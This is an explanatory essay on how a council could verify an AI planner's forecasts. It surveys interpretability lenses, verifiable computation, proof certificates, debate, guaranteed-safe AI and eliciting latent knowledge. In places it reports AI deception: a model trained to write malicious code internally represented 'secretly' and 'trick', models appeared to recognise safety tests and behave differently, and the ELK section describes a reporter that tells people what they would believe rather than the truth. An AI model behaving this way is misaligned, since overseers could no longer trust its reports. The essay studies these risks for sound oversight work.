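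A language model processes each token in layers, and every layer updates a long list of numbers that later layers use. The researchers estimated how small changes to this list affect the words the model produces, immediately or later, and averaged the effect over 1,000 texts. They call the result the Jacobian lens, and they can use it to list the words that the numbers at any point make the model most disposed to say.

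In one test, researchers told the model to work out 3² − 2 silently while it copied a sentence about an old painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens listed "arithmetic" in the earlier layers, then "nine", and then "seven". None of these words appeared in the copied sentence. In another test, they asked the model to think of a sport, and the lens listed "Soccer" just before the model answered. When they swapped the model's internal numbers representing "Soccer" with those representing "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". So the lens finds internal numbers that the model uses to produce its answer.

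About 25 words are strongly active at a time. A list that short never reproduces more than 10% of the variance in the model's internal numbers, a measure of how much they differ from case to case. This percentage isn't the share of the model that the researchers can explain, because a small part of the variance may determine most of the model's output in one task and almost none of it in another.

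Gurnee and colleagues demonstrated this by splitting the model's representation of a concept in two. The part that the lens could put into words made up only 6 or 7% of the variance. When they swapped that part for another concept's, the new concept reached the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the other 93% or so at the same strength did this in only 5%. What the model can report thus depends mostly on the small part, but much of what it does can continue without it. When they suppressed that part, the model still wrote fluently and drew many simple inferences, but it struggled with more complex reasoning.

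That is somewhat encouraging for a reviewer, because a planner would probably use complex reasoning to weigh a plan's consequences. The lens has already revealed things that a model's output did not. In a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code, it listed "secretly" and "trick". In some safety tests it listed "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model had recognised that it was being tested. When the researchers suppressed these representations, the model sometimes showed harmful behaviour that it had not shown before.

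The lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, although Gurnee and colleagues describe extensions to longer phrases. Its word lists are mostly meaningless in about the first third of the layers. Each list also covers only one text, so a list made while the model assesses one traffic scheme may not apply to the next.

Even the words that the lens does provide can be too many for a person to read. An answer of 1,000 tokens, with 25 words for each token at each of 25 layers, produces 625,000 words. Reading them at 160 words a minute, a comfortable speed for following speech, would take about 65 hours. Many of the words repeat from one token to the next, so a reviewer could skip most of them. A program could also search for suspicious words, but the reviewer would need some idea of which words to look for.

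A further experiment shows that such a search could miss a property the model is using. The researchers gave the model a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When they asked it to name the part of speech, "adjective" appeared in the lens while the model was processing the passage. When they asked only for the next word, the model correctly chose "unacceptable", but "adjective" did not appear. A reviewer reading the lens would have found the property only in the first case, although the model used it in both.

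## Checking a prediction without reading the model

The council can check a forecast without reading the model behind it, but it first has to decide what to check. Suppose the transport department reports that closing the main street will add four minutes to the average journey. The department may have run its model incorrectly, or the model may not describe the city accurately. The forecast may also be right, but the council may still find the outcome unacceptable, perhaps because ambulances will arrive late. Each possibility calls for different evidence, since a model that is wrong about the city gives a bad forecast even when the department runs it correctly.

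### How to check a long computation

Although irreducibility rules out shortcuts to computing an answer, it still allows shortcuts to checking one that someone else supplies. For example, finding the two prime factors of a large number can take years, but multiplying them to check takes a moment. The factors are a certificate, which is evidence that lets a checker confirm a claim with much less work than finding the answer. A simulation has no factors to multiply, but a worker who has run it can still convince a checker by answering random questions.

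The sumcheck protocol, which dates from the early 1990s, is the core of many such methods. Suppose a worker claims that adding up g(x, y) = 2x + xy + 3y over the four ways of setting x and y to 0 or 1 gives 11. They proceed as follows:

1. The worker adds up the cases for y but leaves x open, and sends the result, 5x + 3. The checker confirms that its values at x = 0 and x = 1, which are 3 and 8, add up to 11.
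2. The checker picks a random value for x, say 7, at which the formula gives 38. The worker now has to show that g(7, 0) + g(7, 1) = 38.
3. The worker sends g(7, y) as a formula, 10y + 14. The checker confirms that 14 and 24 add up to 38.
4. The checker picks a random y, say 4, at which the formula gives 54. The checker computes g(7, 4) directly, also gets 54, and accepts.

A worker who claimed 12 would have to send a wrong formula in step 1, such as 6x + 3. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so for almost every random x the wrong formula gives a wrong value. The worker must then defend another false claim, which the checker catches with its own calculation at the end. Real systems do the arithmetic modulo a large prime, which gives the checker billions of values to pick from. With 40 variables there are about a trillion terms to add, but the checker needs only 40 rounds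 and one evaluation of g.

Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (2017), in *Delegating Computation*, a full version of work from 2008, apply this to computations in general. They treat a computation as layers of additions and multiplications. The worker claims a certain output, and a sumcheck turns this into a claim about the layer before. Repeating this step eventually produces a claim about the input, which the checker already has. Earlier protocols allowed the worker unlimited computing power, but here an honest worker needs only polynomial time, and the checker's time is nearly proportional to the length of the input. Jin (2024), in *Doubly Efficient Proof Systems*, calls protocols with both properties "doubly efficient".

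The checker also has to do some work for each layer. Computing the millionth row of Rule 30 takes about a trillion cell updates in a million layers, one for each step. The protocol can therefore reduce the checker's work by a factor of up to about a million, ignoring logarithmic factors, but that work still grows with the number of steps. Other proof systems nearly remove this dependence, assuming the worker can't break certain cryptographic functions.

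A checker can even verify claims from a planner whose strategy has no short description. In the decision problem of Allender and colleagues, Arthur can check Merlin's claims in polynomial time, although under a standard assumption no circuit of feasible size can play Merlin well. In their example, Merlin claims that three colours are enough to colour a particular network so that no two connected points match. Arthur picks a random connection and asks for the colours at its two ends. If the colours match, or an answer contradicts an earlier one, that counts against Merlin. Arthur never has to learn how Merlin finds his answers. No real planner could play Merlin on the hardest problems, however, so the protocol of Goldwasser and colleagues is closer to what a council could use.

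### What proofs of inference cost

A proof of inference is evidence that a particular network produced a particular output from a particular input. *ZKTorch* (2025) reports proofs for every model in a standard set of benchmarks for small devices, and for the language model LLaMA-2-7B, on a single server. *Jolt Atlas* (2026) compares its system with an older one, ezkl, on a tiny language model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives times for the system zkLLM. The largest network in the table comes from *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which describes a system from the company MoonMath.ai.

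| System | Parameters in the network | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| ezkl | 250,000 | 237 s | 0.3 s |
| *Jolt Atlas* | 250,000 | 14 s | 0.5 s |
| zkLLM | 7 billion | 388 s | 2.4 s |
| Sable | 32.5 billion | 92.5 s | 18.8 s |

The rows come from different machines and workloads, so they give only a rough idea of progress. Sable's proof covers 4,096 tokens and costs 6.4 cents at public prices. Producing it takes about 50 times as long as running the network. If a traffic simulator had the same overhead, proving a simulated year that took 53 minutes to run would take about 44 hours. The department would do that computing, while the council would only have to check the proof. To show that it had recommended the best of 27 simulated schemes, the department would have to prove all 27 runs.

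Sable's check takes longer than the original computation, which took 1.86 seconds on a powerful graphics processor, but the check used only one core of an ordinary processor. Running the network takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 2.7 × 10^14 altogether. A core that did ten billion operations per second would need more than seven hours to repeat the computation. The checker also doesn't need a copy of the network.

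Sable proves results only for a version of the network that uses whole numbers. That version's most likely next token matches the original network's at 86.3% of positions, so the department would have to plan with the whole-number version for the proof to cover its forecast. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects to proving results about a substitute for the network that runs. Song instead leaves that network unchanged and checks random samples of its computation, with a tolerance for rounding.

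If at least half of the computation is bad, one random check misses this at most half the time, and 105 checks all miss it with probability at most 2^-105. Even a provider that made 2^64 attempts would have less than one chance in a trillion of passing. But a provider can skip just under half of the work and still pass all 105 checks every time. This guarantee may be enough for a customer who suspects a company of substituting a cheaper network. It is less useful to a council, because the department's choice between two schemes could depend on a small part of the computation. Song can lower the threshold from half to a tenth, but this takes more than six times as many checks.

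### Accepting proofs that nobody has read

Mathematicians have recently had to decide whether to accept proofs that are too long to read. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 129 pages and took months to verify, according to Anthropic. DAPLab (2026), a laboratory at Columbia University, reports that Anthropic's Claude took 11 days to produce a version that the proof checker Lean could verify. That version is 13 million lines long, and reading it at one line per second during working hours would take almost two years. A mathematician who trusts Lean can instead read the theorem, which fits on one line, and check that the formal statement matches it.

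OpenAI's release of October 2026, in which only some of the results had this protection, contained errors. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the 722 manuscripts concern 372 problems. About 42% of the main results came with Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* adds that the company revised 14 others to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses or citations.

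The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, Infobae reports, but he worries about the more than half that lack Lean proofs. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* puts the number of problems attempted at about 4,000. The failures matter because a low error rate across many unsolved problems can still produce a large share of false solutions. As an example with invented rates, if the model correctly solved 300 of the 4,000 problems and gave false solutions to 2% of the other 3,700, those 74 false solutions would be about a fifth of all the solutions it claimed. Lean would reject a false proof regardless of how many attempts came before it.

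A Lean proof guarantees the formal statement, which may differ from what people think it means. In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion, with a Lean version. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) finds that the Lean code often imposes stronger conditions than the corresponding results in the written paper, and concludes that the code does not guarantee the written proof. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, who led the study, still thinks the Lean code contains a genuine solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two different proofs.

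Checking the translation of the main results is much less work than checking the proofs. An earlier OpenAI release, for example, filled 249 pages but had only ten results, each with a Lean proof, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. Someone who understands the subject and trusts Lean could compare the ten formal statements with the written ones and skip the proofs. Without a public certificate, outsiders have to rely on those who have seen the proof. In late October, OpenAI said its model had solved part of another famous problem, on Yang–Mills theory, in 1,147 pages. It withheld the proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it.

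A certificate for a result also doesn't show how anyone found it. OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Sutherland advised treating this claim as unverified until other people can use the model, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. A proof of inference could show which network produced a manuscript, but not that the mathematics is correct.

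### Certificates for particular plans

Engineers have long used certificates to show that a system will stay safe, without forecasting its exact path. Suppose a junction has room for 20 waiting cars before the queue blocks the next street. In each cycle of the signals, half of the queue gets through and at most five new cars arrive. If the queue is q now, the next one is at most 0.5q + 5. The whole certificate is one line:

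if q ≤ 20, then the next queue is at most 0.5 × 20 + 5 = 15.

A queue that starts within the limit can therefore never exceed it. This is a simple case of a barrier certificate, which Stephen Prajna and Ali Jadbabaie introduced in 2004. A barrier function, here q − 20, is positive in every unsafe state and zero or negative at the start, and the system's rule can never take it from zero or below to a positive value.

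A Lyapunov function is a quantity that keeps falling until a system reaches its resting point, so it can show that the system settles down. If half the cars in a queue leave in each cycle and exactly five arrive, a queue of ten stays at ten. For any other queue, each cycle halves the distance from ten. The square of that distance is a Lyapunov function, because it falls to a quarter of its previous value each cycle. The logistic-map controller can have a similar Lyapunov function near its fixed point.

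Such certificates can work even when the exact path is irreducible. Suppose ten cars arrive when the next cell of Rule 30's centre column is 1, and none when it is 0. Nobody knows a fast way to predict the queue a billion cycles from now. But a queue that starts at 20 cars or fewer never exceeds 20, because 0.5 × 20 + 10 = 20, so it never blocks the next street. The council could approve the signals for safety without knowing how many cars would be waiting on a given morning.

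With 11 arrivals, the calculation gives 21 and the certificate fails. The guarantee therefore depends on half of the queue always getting through and no more than ten cars ever arriving in a cycle. A councillor can count cars at the junction, but a concert or a closed bridge might one day bring 30 in a cycle. The certificate also covers only what its writers defined as unsafe, so it doesn't protect a pedestrian who can't cross.

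Finding a certificate is often much harder than checking one. In *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2019), Chang, Roohi and Gao used one program to train a small network as the certificate, a Lyapunov function, and another to search for states where the required conditions fail. Each counterexample goes back into training. When the search proves that no counterexample exists, the certificate holds throughout the region, and nobody has to understand the network. The search can require far more computation as the number of variables grows, which is a problem for a system as large as a city.

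### Testing the model against events

The obvious way to check whether a model matches the world is to compare its forecasts with what happens. If the department's network gives each of 200 different events a 90% chance and about 180 of them occur, the council has some reason to trust its next 90% forecast, even if it doesn't know how the network reached its numbers.

A trial takes too long to check predictions about rare events. To show with 95% confidence that a scheme causes a fatal accident on fewer than one day in 10,000, the city would need about 30,000 days without one, or 82 years. The city also can't test a one-time decision, such as demolishing a bridge, before committing to it. The council could check how well the network predicted the effects of demolitions elsewhere. But a capable planner may recommend a scheme because it differs from anything other cities have tried, which makes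 that record weaker evidence. For such plans, the council needs a way to judge the reasons behind a forecast before acting on it.

### Background knowledge in written form

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed in *Learning the Prior* (2020) that an AI should write down the background knowledge that a forecast needs, so that people can make the forecast themselves. Beth Barnes explained the idea further in *Imitative Generalisation* (2021). The AI searches for a body of written claims, z, that maximises

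log(plausibility of z) + log(probability of the past data, given z).

People supply both judgements, or an AI trained to imitate them does. They then use the best z to answer new questions.

Suppose the city lengthened its green lights on the same day it replaced its traffic sensors, and queues have been shorter since. "Longer green lights clear queues" and "new sensors clear queues" fit the record equally well, and a network trained only on the record might rely on either. People might find the claim about sensors a million times less plausible, which lowers its score by about 20 bits, so the search would choose the claim about green lights. The two claims make different predictions for the next time the city replaces its sensors without changing the lights. The formula resembles the total description length used to define epiplexity, except that implausibility to people replaces program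 length.

A useful z might fill a library, which is too much for any single reader to judge, but many readers could divide it up. One person might judge "the northern junctions can take more traffic" from ten supporting claims, while other people judge each of those claims from ten more. Six such levels cover a million claims, and nobody has to consider more than about ten at once.

This works only if each claim makes sense without most of the others. Two claims in distant parts of the library may each look plausible and still contradict each other. The AI may also use regularities it can't put into words, in which case people working from z would predict less well than the AI. The city would then have to choose between better forecasts and forecasts whose grounds people can judge. If AIs help people assess the claims, people also need some protection against bad help.

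### Debate between models

Debate is one proposal for such protection. In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei suggested having two AIs argue for opposite answers while a person judges. They hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to refute. The judge doesn't have to inspect the whole argument, because the opponent can point to its weakest step.

This works well for disputes about a computation. Suppose two AIs run the same traffic simulation for a year and report different final states. The judge asks both for the state halfway through. If their answers match, the disagreement began in the second half; otherwise, it began in the first. After 20 such questions, the judge has narrowed the disagreement from 525,600 minutes to a single minute, which the judge can run independently to see who is wrong. Computer scientists call this refereed delegation. Song notes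 that it needs at least one honest party, and Solberg notes that the computation must be deterministic, so that two honest runs agree.

An argument about the world may have no such procedure for finding its mistake. Barnes and Christiano described this problem in *Debate Update: Obfuscated Arguments Problem* (2020). Suppose one AI argues in 1,000 steps that the closure is harmless. The other has good evidence that the conclusion is false, so at least one step must be wrong, but neither AI knows which. If only one step is flawed, an opponent who picks a step at random has one chance in 1,000 of finding it. A judge who accepts every argument in which nobody can locate a flaw will then accept the false conclusion. But if the judge rejects an argument whenever the opponent insists that it has a flaw somewhere, long arguments that are correct will be rejected too.

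*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) offers a partial answer. One AI, the prover, breaks a claim into parts, and another, the estimator, gives each part a probability of being true. The estimator can spread its doubt over many parts without knowing which one is false. Under certain assumptions, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as a dishonest opponent.

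One of these assumptions is that the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts don't reverse the conclusion. A chain of 1,000 independent, necessary steps is not stable. If each step is 99.9% likely, the chance that they all hold is about 37%, but if each is 99.99% likely, it is about 90%. No judge could reliably tell a 99.9% likely step from a 99.99% likely one. An argument that a closure is safe because each of many junctions will handle the traffic could easily have this form, so the department would need a shorter argument or one with independent lines of support.

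Experiments with current models also give mixed results. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels and colleagues, 2025) measured how well weaker AIs oversee stronger ones in four games. When the stronger AI was rated 400 points higher on a chess-style scale, the overseer succeeded about 52% of the time in debate and between 9% and 14% of the time in the other three games. Debate did best, but a council would be unlikely to approve an irreversible scheme based on a check that failed nearly half the time.

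### A world model that people can audit

Another approach is to prove that a plan is safe in a separate model of the world, written for people to audit. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes this approach, in which a specification states which outcomes are acceptable and a verifier produces a certificate that the AI's behaviour meets the specification in that model. The queue certificate is a small example. Its world model is that half of the queue leaves and at most ten cars arrive, its specification is that the queue never exceeds 20, and its proof is one line.

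This separates the model that people check from the one the planner uses. The department's network can be any size and use any regularity it finds, while the auditable model only has to describe how bad things could get. The auditable model can therefore be good enough for rejecting a dangerous scheme even if it is far too crude for choosing one.

Critics doubt that anyone can write such a model for the systems that matter most. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to symbols, and that people lack the detailed models and measurements needed to extend strong guarantees to systems such as human bodies and societies. Supporters can reply that a model may use wide ranges in place of exact values, but wider ranges make safety harder to prove. If the department allowed for 30 arrivals per cycle instead of ten, the junction would need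 room for 60 cars before the same proof worked. The council might then have to reject a scheme that would have been safe.

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme on this approach. Since then, AI has made proofs much easier to obtain. The formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 29,500 intermediate theorems behind it, which suggests that by 2026 length alone was no longer a decisive obstacle to a machine-checked proof. But that proof rests on axioms mathematicians had already agreed on, and there are none for a city, so somebody still has to write down how drivers will respond to a closed street and find out whether that description is true.

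### When the answer is in the wrong terms

Even a correct model can leave the council's question unanswered. Christiano, Cotra and Xu describe this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). In their main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's camera will show. For one plan, it predicts that the camera will show the diamond in place. But the plan may let a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The prediction would be right, and the AI's internal model may even include the theft, but the owner wants to know whether the diamond is still there.

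The department could face the same problem if it judged schemes by the queues its sensors measure. One scheme might shorten those queues by sending drivers down a side street without sensors, where they wait just as long. The network's forecast of the sensor readings would be accurate, so it would pass tests against later readings. A proof of inference would confirm that the network made this forecast, and a barrier certificate could show that the measured queue never exceeds 20 cars. A council that thought of the side street could send someone to look, but it may not know what to ask about an unfamiliar scheme.

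One might train a second network, a reporter, to read the first network's internal numbers and answer questions such as "Will drivers wait less?" People would supply the right answers for cases they understand. But two very different reporters would do equally well in this training. One translates what the first network represents about drivers into an answer. The other predicts what a person who saw the sensor readings would believe, and gives that as its answer. The two agree on every case that people label correctly and differ only when the readings mislead people, which is when the council needs a true answer.

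Christiano, Cotra and Xu consider several ways to favour the honest translator, such as preferring reporters that are simpler or take less computation. For each, they describe a possible world in which it fails. For example, if the predictor represents traffic in a way that has little in common with human concepts, translating its knowledge may take a longer program than imitating a person. A preference for simplicity would then select the imitator. They want a method that works in the worst case, so a method that fails their test may still work on many real networks.

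*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (Mallen and colleagues, 2023) gives some reason for optimism. The researchers trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in a question. They then trained simple probes, which read an answer from a model's internal numbers, on questions without that name. When "Bob" appeared, the best probe recovered 89% of the accuracy lost in the model's stated answers, by the paper's measure, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train it. The models evidently still represented the right answer in a usable form when they gave a wrong one. But the researchers knew the right answers in these tests, so they could tell when a probe had failed. The council would most need a probe for an effect that no sensor records and no councillor has thought of, and it would then have no right answers to check the probe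 against.
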